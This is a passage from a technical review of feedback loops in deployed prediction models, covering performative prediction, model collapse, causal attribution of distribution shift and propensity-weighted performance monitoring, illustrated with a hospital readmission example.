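Detecting the effect of a small alteration can require a lot of data. Suppose the hospital raises the predicted risk from 26.7% to 31.7% for half of its frail patients, which lowers their actual risk by 2.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 4,800 frail patients in each group, or four years of admissions. A larger alteration would need fewer patients, but it would measure the average response over a wider range instead of the derivative at the current model.

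Both papers assume that the distribution map stays fixed over time, satisfies the sensitivity condition and changes smoothly with the parameters. When the response to the model is unknown, they also assume that the statistical family used to estimate it contains the true response. To turn an interval for the current model into one for the stable model, the analyst widens it by a bound on the distance between the two models. After t rounds this bound is B(εβ/γ)ᵗ, where B bounds the initial distance. For the hospital, the distance is 13.3 points at the start and 0.4 points after five rounds. Calculating the bound requires an upper limit on ε, and Gao, Wen and colleagues say that such limits have to be established separately from their estimate of ∇G.

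The assumption of a fixed map matters most for attribution. If the hospital tries the altered model one month after the original and the new drug arrives in between, the estimated feedback effect will include the drug's effect. Running both versions in the same month on randomly chosen patients avoids this problem, because the drug reaches both groups alike and any difference between them beyond chance must come from the model.

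## Simulations in which the feedback is built in

A simulation can make the same kind of comparison without patients. The researcher writes the rule by which predictions affect later data, so nobody has to infer the cause of a shift. The researcher can then rerun the same population without the rule, and the difference between the two runs is the feedback effect. Simulations therefore show what values the shift measures take when feedback is the only cause of shift, and how those values relate to harm. They cannot show whether real borrowers, nurses or doctors respond as the rule assumes.

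### Recourse in a closed population

Altmeyer and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly gives rejected applicants advice on how to reverse the decision. In each of 50 rounds, an algorithm works out what each person in a random 5% of the rejected class would have to change to be accepted. They all follow the advice, and the classifier then trains further on the altered records. This is a lot of advice. If the 5% is always drawn from those still in the rejected class, about 92% of those initially rejected will have moved by the last round (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

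The experiments covered three types of classifier: logistic regression, a small neural network, and an ensemble of five such networks. They used four artificial datasets of 1,000 points with two features each, and samples of 5,000 records from two credit datasets and one on Californian house prices. They also covered five methods of generating advice. The simplest searches for the smallest change that takes a person across the decision boundary, while others search for profiles that are realistic, varied, or confidently classified. Each experiment ran five times.

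Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) showed statistically significant shifts in both the data and the model across nearly all combinations. The shifts appeared within a few rounds and grew steadily. The first and last classifiers disagreed by up to nearly 25% on artificial data with overlapping classes, where even the least damaging methods of advice lowered the F-score by 5 to 10 percentage points. On one credit dataset, the F-score fell by more than 10 points on average. The effects were generally largest for logistic regression.

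The size of the data shift was a poor guide to the other effects. On the overlapping data, the method that caused the smallest data shift also caused the largest model shift. When a straight line could separate the classes perfectly, both kinds of shift were substantial but the F-score hardly fell.

These results can be read causally only because the population is closed. Nobody joins or leaves, and nobody's features change except through advice, so any real difference between the first and last records must come from recourse. The same MMD at a real bank could not be attributed to recourse alone, because new applicants arrive every month and the economy changes.

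Even with a closed population, the model shift may come from extra training rather than from the advice. Each round, the classifier starts from its previous parameters and makes ten more passes through the data, for a total of 500 extra passes. Some measures would rise even if nobody received advice. For example, training a logistic regression for longer on perfectly separable data keeps increasing its weights and pushes its predictions towards 0% and 100%, so parameter distance and decisiveness both increase. A run with the same 500 passes and no advice would give the right baseline.

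The loss in F-score also depends on the assumption that the lender treats everyone who has followed the advice as creditworthy. The classifier therefore learns to treat people just across the old boundary as good risks, and misclassifies some test records from the original population. If the advice really did make people creditworthy, the new labels would be correct and the old test records would no longer be a fair test. Altmeyer and colleagues also found that they could reduce the shifts by asking people to move further past the boundary, which takes more effort from each person.

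### Intensive-care models that learn from prevented deaths

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used real records of 130,000 patients at two hospital systems in New York and Boston. They simulated what happens when a model's warnings save patients and the records used for retraining include those patients' survival.

The simulations' central assumption is the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that clinicians act on and turn into a good outcome. It combines adherence with the effect of treatment, and the simulations use rates of 0, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%. The hospital's follow-up would have a rate of 50%, because it prevents 40 of the 80 readmissions among flagged patients. The main simulations also assume that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classifies as safe die because staff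 pay them less attention.

In the first scenario, a model predicts death after admission to intensive care. Vaid and colleagues divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one, changed outcomes in the next according to the assumptions, and retrained the model with those changes in place. After every retraining, they reset the threshold so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who died. With an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Specificity therefore fell by 17 percentage points, a relative loss of 39%, which is the top of the 9–39% range that HealthDay reported. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three retrainings.

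Surprisingly, an intervention rate of only 5% lowers specificity more than the further increase to 50% does. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no effect, 0.48 at a rate of 5% and 0.41 at 50%. The neglect assumption may explain part of this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 0.44 flags 90 of them. It leaves 396 of the other 900 unflagged. Interventions at the 5% rate prevent four or five deaths, while neglect causes about four among those 396. The total number of deaths hardly changes, but at the old threshold the model now flags only 86% of the patients who die.

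To get back to 90%, the model has to flag more patients who look healthy, because the neglected patients looked healthy too. If the deaths below the threshold were spread evenly among the unflagged patients, specificity would fall to about 0.31. Missed deaths are probably closer to the threshold, so the actual drop from neglect would be smaller. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

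These records cover more than a decade, so unlike the recourse experiments, they also contain outside changes. Comparing against a run with a rate of zero removes much of that problem, since both runs use the same patients. Vaid and colleagues also shuffled the admission dates, which made little difference to the results.

In the second scenario, a model that predicts acute kidney injury is already in use when developers build a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. At a rate of 5%, the kidney model prevents 18 of these deaths, and the new model's specificity falls from 0.63 to 0.58. At 50%, the kidney model prevents 185, and specificity falls to 0.54. The new model's developers would find no effects of their own model if they looked, because it has not yet made a prediction. From their point of view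 the shift is exogenous, although another model caused it.

The third scenario runs both models at once. When clinicians act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other's prediction becomes out of date, even if neither model retrains. If clinicians act on 10% of correct warnings, 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions become invalid. At 75%, the numbers are 5,841 and 6,962, and the share of kidney predictions that are both valid and correct falls from 45% to 33%.

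Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies for the first two scenarios: adding a feature that marked patients whose care a prediction had influenced, and removing those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance. Both require a record of which predictions clinicians acted on. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports the team's recommendation that health systems promptly start keeping such a record.

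Simulation can also show whether a lower score reflects a worse model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated the use of a published model without changing it. Some previously untreated patients whom the model flagged received treatment, and some of those treatments prevented the bad outcome. As the probabilities that a flagged patient is treated and that treatment works approached 1, the measured AUC dropped significantly, although the model's true performance did not change. The small hospital's AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.58 for the same reason. A simulation keeps the outcomes that patients would have had without follow-up, and the AUC is still 0.68 on those outcomes.

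### Naive updating and the hospital's cycle

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain why retraining goes wrong even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let ρ₀ be a risk score trained before any score was in use. It estimates E[Y | X]. Once staff receive ρ₀ and act on it, the next score, ρ₁, estimates

E[ Y | X, do(ρ₀) ]

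which is the risk of patients whose carers have seen ρ₀. Replacing ρ₀ with ρ₁ removes the circumstances in which ρ₁ was correct. Liley and colleagues call this naive updating and compare it to influenza vaccination. Vaccination lowers the risk of influenza, and a model trained on the later records could suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary.

For a given type of patient, repeated naive updating follows the rule

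ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

where e counts the rounds and h gives the actual risk that results from acting on a score. Liley and colleagues assume that each round brings new patients from the same population, that each score fits the latest round perfectly and ignores earlier ones, and that a higher score leads to a stronger intervention. The function h then slopes downwards, and exactly one score predicts its own effect correctly. If h is smooth and its slope at that point is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at that point. If the response is weak enough, they converge. The two versions of the nurses' proportional effort, with slopes of −1 and −0.5, are an example of each.

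The hospital's 30% rule makes h jump instead of slope, so the theorem does not cover it. Round by round, the hospital's alternation between 160 and 120 readmissions looks like this:

| Round | Predicted risk, frail patients | Patients flagged | Actual risk, frail patients | All readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no model | 0 | 40% | 160 |
| 1 | 40% | 200 | 20% | 120 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 40% | 160 |
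| 3 | 40% | 200 | 20% | 120 |

Every model matches its training records exactly but is wrong by 20 percentage points as soon as the hospital uses it. Readmissions average 140 a month over the cycle, compared with 120 if the hospital had kept the first model.

The measured shift depends on which rounds the analyst compares. Each round differs from the previous one by a population stability index (PSI) of 0.013 on readmission, and consecutive models disagree on 20% of patients. But every even-numbered round has the same distribution as round 0, so an analyst who compared only those rounds with the original reference window would find no shift.

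Training on all past records instead of only the latest does not end the cycle. The predicted risk of frail patients after each round would be 40%, 30%, 26.7%, 30%, 28%, 30% and 28.6%. From the third value onwards, the prediction alternates between meeting the rule for flagging and falling short of it, so these patients are still flagged every other round. With sampling noise, the flags would switch less regularly. As records accumulate, the change in predicted risk between rounds shrinks towards zero, and so does any measure based on predicted probabilities, but disagreement stays at 20%.

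Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting models can appear to perform worse than the one it replaces, because interventions have changed the outcomes used to judge it. An owner might therefore reject a real improvement. In one alternative to naive updating, which they call successive adjuvancy, users keep acting on the old score and use the new one only to add interventions. At the small hospital, the nurses would continue to follow up the 200 patients flagged by the first model, the second model would flag nobody else, and readmissions would stay at 120. In general, though, this approach can require ever more interventions, and in some simulated cases the scores became chaotic. Another remedy is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom no score is calculated.

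### Whether a cycle identifies feedback

Seasonal changes can produce a cycle that reverses with every retraining, even without feedback, if they happen to coincide with the retraining schedule. Few other outside influences are likely to match that schedule, which is why such a cycle looks like good evidence of feedback. Suppose the hospital retrains every April and October, follow-up has no effect, and frail patients' risk is 40% in winter and 20% in summer. The model trained on winter records flags frail patients all summer, when their risk is 20%, and the model trained on summer records flags nobody in winter, when it is 40%. The resulting records exactly match the feedback cycle in the table.

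People can also produce a cycle without using the model. If managers hire temporary nurses after a bad half-year and let them go after a good one, readmissions will rise and fall in turn. This is also a feedback loop, but it runs through the published readmission rate, so switching off the model would not stop it. Flags can also switch by chance, when frail patients' true risk is close to 30% and each retrained model estimates it as slightly above or below that level. Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out, because if it were the cause, readmissions would have no consistent relation to the flags.

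Changing the retraining schedule would help distinguish feedback from the effects of winter. If the hospital retrained every two months, or at irregular intervals, a feedback cycle would follow the new schedule, unlike a seasonal one. This test works only if nothing else changes along with the schedule. Liley and colleagues say that accurate data from earlier rounds could reveal an oscillation, but that it is hard to tell whether an old model's errors come from drift or from interventions. They expect that a firm answer will generally require observing patients' characteristics more than once per round.

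The absence of a cycle is even weaker evidence. With proportional effort, each swing in frail patients' risk is half the size of the previous one, falling from 20 percentage points to 10 and then 5. With 200 frail patients in each month, the difference between two months' rates has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Only the first two swings would stand out, and a hospital that began keeping records after them would see nothing unusual.

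Self-fulfilling loops need not oscillate, because a higher prediction makes the outcome more likely and h slopes upwards. In the biased-coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, the predicted probability would rise from 70% to 74% and then 74.8%, approaching 75%, which looks like an ordinary trend levelling off. The intensive-care model, whose feedback was part of the simulation, also levelled off, after declining.

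### Models whose predictions become the outcomes

In some systems, the model's predictions influence the outcomes it is later trained on. A house-price model gives an estimate, a buyer pays roughly that amount, and the sale enters the next training set. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) treats each round of training, prediction and response as a transformation of the current data distribution. Each round therefore starts from the distribution the previous round produced, whereas Perdomo and colleagues' distribution map depends only on the deployed model.

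They prove conditions under which the distribution of prediction errors either shrinks to a single point at zero or spreads without limit. They tested this on artificial regression data with 2,000 records and ten features. With probability p, called usage, the simulation drew a new outcome from a normal distribution centred on the model's prediction, with variance equal to s times the model's current squared error. The number s is called adherence, although a higher value means people follow the prediction less closely.

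| Usage p | Adherence s | What happened to prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | shrank towards zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | stayed almost the same |
| 1 | 3 | spread without limit |

A rough calculation explains the pattern. If v₀ is the error variance on real outcomes and v is the current error variance, then once new records have replaced the old ones, the variance is about

(1 − p) · v₀ + p · s · v

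With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the variance settles at 98.9% of v₀, a drop that would be very hard to notice. With p = 1, each replacement multiplies the variance by s.

Feedback is hard to detect when it shrinks the model's errors. The inputs never change in these experiments, so every measure of covariate shift is zero. A detector such as DDM, which responds only to rising errors, gives no alarm. The model looks almost perfect because buyers pay what it predicts, even if the houses would have sold for a different price without it. Veprikov and colleagues tested only linear models on artificial data, so the experiments illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs.

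A recommender system can have a feedback loop that does not depend on learning. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) simulated a user whose interest in an item grows with each positive response to it and shrinks with each negative one. Interests drifted to extremes under all four methods of choosing items, including random choice, though random choice slowed the drift. Adding unbiased noise to the user's interests did not stop the drift, but occasional resets limited it. An analyst who saw interests become extreme could conclude that exposure to recommendations had an effect, but not that the learning algorithm was responsible.

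### Refitting a model to its own samples

Generative models, which produce text, images or artificial records, can be trained on the output of earlier versions of themselves. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse. The simplest simulation of it draws 100 values from a normal distribution, estimates their mean and variance by maximum likelihood, draws 100 new values from the fitted distribution, and repeats.

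The maximum-likelihood estimate divides the squared deviations from the sample mean by n, so on average it is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. In each round the variance changes by a random factor:

σ²ₖ₊₁ = σ²ₖ · C / 100

Here C follows a chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. Its mean is 99, so the expected variance falls by 1% a round. The standard deviation of the random factor is 14%, so the fall is too small to see in any single round, and the variance rises in about 45% of rounds. An analyst would need about 310,000 values in each of two independent samples to detect a 1% difference in variance with 80% power.

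After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37% of the original. A few runs with large variances raise this average, and in the median run only about 13% remains. The mean also moves, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Comparing each sample with the previous one makes the change especially hard to detect. A standard test for a difference in means assumes that both samples vary independently around their true means. Here the new sample varies around the mean of the old one, so their means tend to be closer than those of independent samples from an unchanging distribution. A test at the 5% level would therefore raise an alarm in only about 0.6% of rounds. Comparing new samples with the original 100 values, kept as a fixed reference window, would usually reveal the total change easily.

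Correcting the bias in the variance estimate, by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance constant but does not prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still goes to zero in practically every run. With 100 values per round, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 36% of the original, while rare runs with very large variances keep the average at 100%. The paper also shows that the number of rounds needed for collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so collapse could be very slow for models trained on large datasets.

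Rare cases disappear sooner than common ones. Suppose a hospital generates 1,000 artificial patient records, estimates the frequency of each type of patient from them, uses those frequencies to generate the next 1,000, and so on. The formula of Suresh and colleagues gives a type with five records at the start about a 42% chance of vanishing within ten rounds, and a type that vanishes cannot come back. A PSI with broad bins would probably not register the loss.

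All these examples replace the old data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared three ways of retraining linear regressions on outcomes generated by earlier versions. When each model learned only from the previous model's outputs, test error grew in proportion to the number of rounds. When the amount of generated data increased each round but still came only from the latest model, the error grew logarithmically. When the data from all earlier rounds stayed in the training set, the error never exceeded a fixed limit.

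*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives exact conditions for normally distributed data that accumulate over rounds. Starting from n real values, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n times the true variance. With 100 real values, it stays at or above 98% of the true variance however many rounds follow. If each round's data replace the previous data instead, it falls to 37% after 100 rounds.

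The estimates converge to the true distribution if fresh real data keep arriving fast enough. Let rₜ be the real share of the batch added in round t, and wₜ the batch's share of all data collected so far. Convergence occurs exactly when

Σₜ rₜ · wₜ = ∞

Any fixed share of real records above zero satisfies this condition, even if nobody can tell which records are real. With batches of equal size, wₜ shrinks like 1/t, so a real share that falls like 1/log t still satisfies it, but one that falls like 1/√t does not. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimated mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, and more and more slowly as the generated share rises above half.

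If no new real data arrive, accumulating data keeps the estimates close to the truth but does not make them converge to it. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so successive versions of the model become more alike. Measures of model shift therefore approach zero even though some of the error from the early rounds remains.

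## Causal analysis of monitoring records

A hospital can't rerun last year without its model, as one could in a simulation, but it has logs of its patients, predictions and outcomes. Analysts can combine such logs with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Some do this to find out which part of the data-generating process has changed, and others to keep measuring a model's accuracy after people have begun to act on its predictions. In both cases the graph adds information that the logs lack, because different causes can produce identical logs.

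### Dividing a change among mechanisms

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, split a joint distribution into mechanisms. Each mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. If frailty F affects both follow-up A and readmission Y, and follow-up also affects readmission, then

P(F, A, Y) = P(F) · P(A | F) · P(Y | F, A)

The method assumes that any one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. A new nursing home would change P(F), a new rule for the nurses would change P(A | F), and a new drug would change P(Y | F, A).

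Consider a variant of the hospital where nurses followed up a random quarter of frail patients before the model and a random three quarters afterwards. Meanwhile, a nursing home opens and the number of frail patients rises from 200 to 300 a month. As before, a frail patient's risk is 40% without follow-up and 20% with it, and everyone else's is 10%. The attribution takes four steps:

1. Estimate every mechanism twice, from the old records and from the new ones.
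2. Compute the number of readmissions for each combination of old and new mechanisms. P(Y | F, A) has not changed here, so only four combinations differ.
3. Switch the mechanisms from old to new one at a time, and note how much each switch changes the number of readmissions.
4. Repeat this for every possible order, and average each mechanism's contributions.

| Readmissions per month | Old follow-up rate | New follow-up rate |
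|---|---|---|
| 200 frail patients | 150 | 130 |
| 300 frail patients | 175 | 145 |

The additional frail patients add 25 readmissions if the analyst switches P(F) first, but only 15 if follow-up has already increased. The average is 20. In the same way, the increase in follow-up prevents 20 or 30 readmissions, for an average of 25. The outcome mechanism contributes nothing. These averages are Shapley values, which come from a theory about how to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly:

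φⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) )

Here n is the number of mechanisms, T is a set of mechanisms that the analyst has switched before mechanism j, and v(T) is the resulting change in readmissions. The contributions always add up to the total change, which here is 20 − 25 = −5. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would see it fall from 15.0% to 14.5% and might conclude that little had changed.

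Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped create the method, object to averaging over all orders in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, because some orders contradict the causal graph. If causes always come before their effects in the order, the additional frail patients account for +25 readmissions and follow-up for −30. In simulations of prices and sales, this ordered calculation came closer to the true contributions than Shapley values did when both variables changed. But the researchers had defined the true contributions by the causal order, so the result partly follows from the definition. Ordered attribution also requires much less computation. According to *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), Shapley values for K + 1 mechanisms require estimates for 2^(K+1) combinations, while a single causal path requires K. With 20 mechanisms,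 Shapley values require about a million estimates and a single path requires 19.

Sampling noise can also make an unchanged mechanism appear to contribute to the shift, so Budhathoki and colleagues test each mechanism first. They pool the records from both windows, label each with its window, and test whether a variable still depends on the label given its direct causes. If the test finds no dependence, they treat the mechanism as unchanged, estimate it from the pooled records and set its contribution to zero. Zhou and colleagues found the attributions unstable when they compared months with about 30 daily records each.

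Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which one to four inputs add up to a target and the size of every shift is known. With 500 records and shifts of 1 to 5 units, the errors for all variables together averaged 0.29 units when they fitted the mechanisms by linear regression, which matched how they had generated the data. More flexible models made of many decision trees were less accurate, especially for large shifts.

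They also compared men and women in 30,718 US census records from 1994, using a graph in which education affects occupation and both affect income. They attributed nearly all of the difference in the share of people earning more than $50,000 to one mechanism, the distribution of occupation given education. They suggest that this mechanism differs because men and women choose different subjects to study and women do more unpaid care. Neither factor is in the graph, so the analysis could identify which mechanism differed but not why.

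*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same calculation to a change in a model's performance. A mechanism gets a contribution of zero if it has not shifted, or if its shift never affects performance.

### Treating time as a variable

An analyst without a causal graph can try to learn one from the data. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) adds time to the graph as a variable that nothing else can cause. The variables with an arrow from time are those whose mechanisms have changed. The goal is to find a drift-reversing intervention, a set of variables that someone could control to restore the earlier distribution.

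In their example, a street is dry in the evening because a timer has turned off the sprinkler, which also turns off when it rains. Turning the sprinkler on would make the street wet again. But if the sprinkler ran regardless of the weather, it would no longer depend on rain as it did before. The full intervention therefore covers each variable that time directly affects and all of that variable's causes, here the sprinkler and the weather. If the intervention may take the weather into account, controlling the sprinkler is enough.

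The researchers tested this on artificial records modelled on two real datasets, one from a census and one on Portuguese students, and changed selected mechanisms partway through. They used the PC algorithm, which infers a graph from tests of conditional independence. It recovered the graphs poorly even without drift. For the census dataset it got 19 of 38 arrows right, reversed nine and missed ten. For the student dataset it got only eight of 26 right and reversed 16.

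The arrows from time were more reliable. When women became more likely to work in technical jobs, the algorithm linked time to occupation in nine of ten runs. When inflation raised three financial variables, it linked time to all three in eight of ten runs. When a support programme enrolled female students, it identified the changed variable in every run. These changes were abrupt, with thousands of records before and after each one, so the results are encouraging for large shifts but provide little evidence about small ones.

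### A changed mechanism can have more than one cause

At the original hospital, no patients received follow-up before the model was deployed, and every frail patient received it afterwards. Suppose the graph contains only frailty and readmission. The Shapley method assigns the whole drop of 40 readmissions to P(Y | F), and an analysis that includes time as a variable finds an arrow from time to readmission. Both results correctly indicate that the outcome mechanism changed, but they would be the same whether follow-up or the new drug changed it.

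Even with follow-up added to the graph, the analyst cannot calculate the separate contributions of follow-up and the drug from these records. Follow-up would change P(A | F) and the drug would change P(Y | F, A), but the calculation requires a frail patient's risk with follow-up under the old outcome mechanism. No frail patient in the old records received follow-up, while all of those in the new records did.

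The preliminary test adds to the problem because it compares readmission between the windows only among patients with the same frailty and the same follow-up. No frail patients in one window had the same follow-up as those in the other, so the test cannot find a change among them. The analyst would then treat the outcome mechanism as unchanged and attribute all 40 prevented readmissions to follow-up, even if the drug had prevented every one. When follow-up was left out of the graph, analysis of the same records indicated a change in the outcome mechanism, so the conclusion depends on the choice of graph.

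Learning the graph from the records does not identify the cause of the drop. Among patients with the same frailty and follow-up, readmission does not depend on time, and among patients with the same frailty in the same period, it does not depend on follow-up. The PC algorithm could therefore remove the arrows from time and follow-up to readmission, which would leave the drop unexplained. Komnick and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the graph is faithful, meaning that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies it. A deployment that switches everyone's treatment on the same day violates that assumption.

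In performative prediction, an endogenous shift is one that the deployed system causes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "endogenous drift" for a change in how a variable inside the graph responds to its causes, whatever brought the change about. A change in the outcome mechanism is a special case called "target drift". "Exogenous drift" is a change in variables that have no causes in the graph. With only frailty and readmission in the graph, follow-up and the drug would both cause endogenous drift in this sense, although the drug has nothing to do with the system. A triage model that changes which patients arrive would cause exogenous drift, even though the system is responsible.

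### Putting predictions and decisions in the graph

A causal graph can be used to trace a shift back to the system only if it includes the system's predictions and what people did in response. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose such graphs in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and sends some of them special offers. The map's overall view shows how features lead to predictions and predictions to decisions. More detailed views show the steps inside each subsystem and the settings and conditions that can alter them, such as a model's version or the age of a data table. A separate view covers the outside world, including customers' real activity, which the company knows only through its records.

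When someone notices a shift, the investigation proceeds through the views:

1. Find the subsystem whose output best explains the shift, for instance by Shapley attribution.
2. Look inside it for a fault, such as a failed job or a parsing error.
3. If the shift was already present in the incoming data, test whether known outside influences explain it.

The last step ends in "cannot determine" when customers' activity has changed but none of its known causes has. The cause may be a hidden outside influence or an undiscovered fault inside the system.

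Arrows also run from the system back to the world, for example from the decision to contact a customer to the offer that the customer receives. An investigator has to follow these arrows to see the feedback. The procedure classes a shift as external if it traces back to a cause in the outside world. Receiving an offer is an event in the outside world, so a change in activity due to the company's own offers could be classed as external unless someone also checks what caused the offers. Offers sent this month may also change next month's activity, which next month's predictions use. Shapley attribution requires a graph without cycles, so each month would need its own set of variables.

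Leest and colleagues' method would require records that link each decision to the data behind it, but they note that current tools usually track whole tables or columns. They illustrate the maps with invented scenarios and run no experiments. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found a similar gap, with many proposing designs or prototypes and fewer evaluating them in realistic use.

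Some of the same researchers did test a narrower idea in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which separates changes in the population from faults in the software that records it. Suppose a music service's data show that users have become less active. If they really are listening less, more of them will cancel. If the software has instead failed to match some users with their listening records, cancellations will stay the same.

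Existing methods for estimating a model's current performance without new outcomes assume one explanation or the other. Importance weighting gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, which suits a population change. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which suits a recording fault. The table shows the average error of each method in estimating the F-score of a model that predicts cancellations:

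| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The new method reproduces both changes on old records whose outcomes are known. The analyst recreates each known fault in these records, for example by deleting the same share of ages, and then weights the records to match the current population, using only features that the fault has not affected. The analyst then runs the model on the altered records and compares its predictions with the known outcomes.

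The researchers evaluated this on 12 benchmark datasets and on data about cancellations, taxi trips and loans. They simulated the faults and assumed that an operator had already identified them. For cancellations with missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was best in most comparisons, but assuming no change worked better for the F-score on loans with missing values.

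The method also estimates how much accuracy an owner would regain by repairing a particular fault. In a 12-week illustration, one widespread fault mattered little, while correcting an error in currency units would have helped most in week 9. Without the adjustment for population change, the same repair appeared slightly harmful. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

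As that failure suggests, the weighting is limited under feedback because it assumes that people with the same features still have the same outcomes as before. At the original hospital, the inputs have not changed and the software has no fault, so the method would not reweight the old records. If flags are treated as forecasts of readmission, it would estimate an accuracy of 80%, but the observed accuracy is 76%.

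### Accuracy after people act on predictions

To tell whether a model's apparent accuracy has fallen because the model got worse or because follow-up care worked, an analyst needs a measure that accounts for treatment. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) develop several such measures for a model that predicts each patient's risk of readmission within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment.

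Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients predicted to be readmitted who are readmitted. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of the other patients who are not. Both can mislead once clinicians respond to the predictions. Patients with a high predicted risk are more likely to receive follow-up, which prevents some readmissions, so the observed PPV is too low. The bias remains if treated patients are excluded, because untreated patients tend to be at lower risk, which lowers PPV further and makes NPV too high.

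For example, suppose the hospital's records divide the 200 frail patients into very frail and mildly frail, and the 800 others into older and younger. The model still flags all the frail patients and nobody else. Nurses follow up most of the very frail patients, half of the mildly frail and half of the older patients.

| Group | Patients | Risk without follow-up | Chance of no follow-up | Patients without follow-up | Their readmissions | Weighted readmissions |
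|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very frail (flagged) | 100 | 60% | 10% | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Mildly frail (flagged) | 100 | 20% | 50% | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Older | 200 | 25% | 50% | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Younger | 600 | 5% | 100% | 600 | 30 | 30 |

If nobody received follow-up, 80 of the 200 flagged patients would return, a PPV of 40%. Among the flagged patients who did not receive follow-up, 16 of 60 returned, or 27%. For unflagged patients, the true NPV is 90%, but the NPV among those without follow-up is 92%.

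Inverse-propensity weighting corrects both figures. A patient's propensity is the chance of receiving the treatment that the patient did receive, given the recorded features. The analyst divides each readmission by that propensity:

PPV without follow-up = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{Yᵢ = 1, Aᵢ = 0} / p(Aᵢ = 0 | Xᵢ)

The sum runs over the n flagged patients, and 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Each very frail patient who goes without follow-up represents ten patients like them. The six readmissions in that group count as 60, and the ten among the mildly frail count as 20. The total is 80 of 200, or 40%. The same calculation restores the NPV to 90%.

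### A chart for detecting decay

A hospital that wants a prompt warning can't simply recompute these figures every month. It doesn't know when a decline might begin, and repeated checks produce false alarms. Feng and colleagues use CUSUM charts, short for cumulative sum, which engineers developed to monitor production lines. For PPV without follow-up, the chart at time t shows

C(t) = max over τ of Σᵢ₌τᵗ ( c − 1{Yᵢ = 1, Aᵢ = 0} / pᵢ ) · 1{patient i is flagged}

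where c is the lowest acceptable PPV and pᵢ is the propensity. If the true PPV equals c, the terms average zero and the sum drifts up and down by chance. If it is lower, the sum tends to rise. Taking the maximum over all starting points τ means that nobody has to guess when the decline began. The chart raises an alarm when it crosses a control limit, which the analyst sets to keep false alarms below a chosen rate.

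Suppose the hospital accepts a PPV of 38% and charts unweighted data from only the flagged patients who received no follow-up. Each month has 60 such patients and 16 readmissions, so the sum rises by an average of 60 × 0.38 − 16 = 6.8 a month, with chance variation of about 4. The chart will eventually raise an alarm, although neither the patients nor the model has changed.

Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for what should trigger an alarm:

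- Average accuracy: the overall PPV or NPV for either treatment falls below its threshold.
- Subgroup accuracy: PPV or NPV falls below its threshold in any of several groups chosen in advance.
- Over-confidence: predicted risks are more extreme than actual risks for some kind of patient, by more than a set tolerance.

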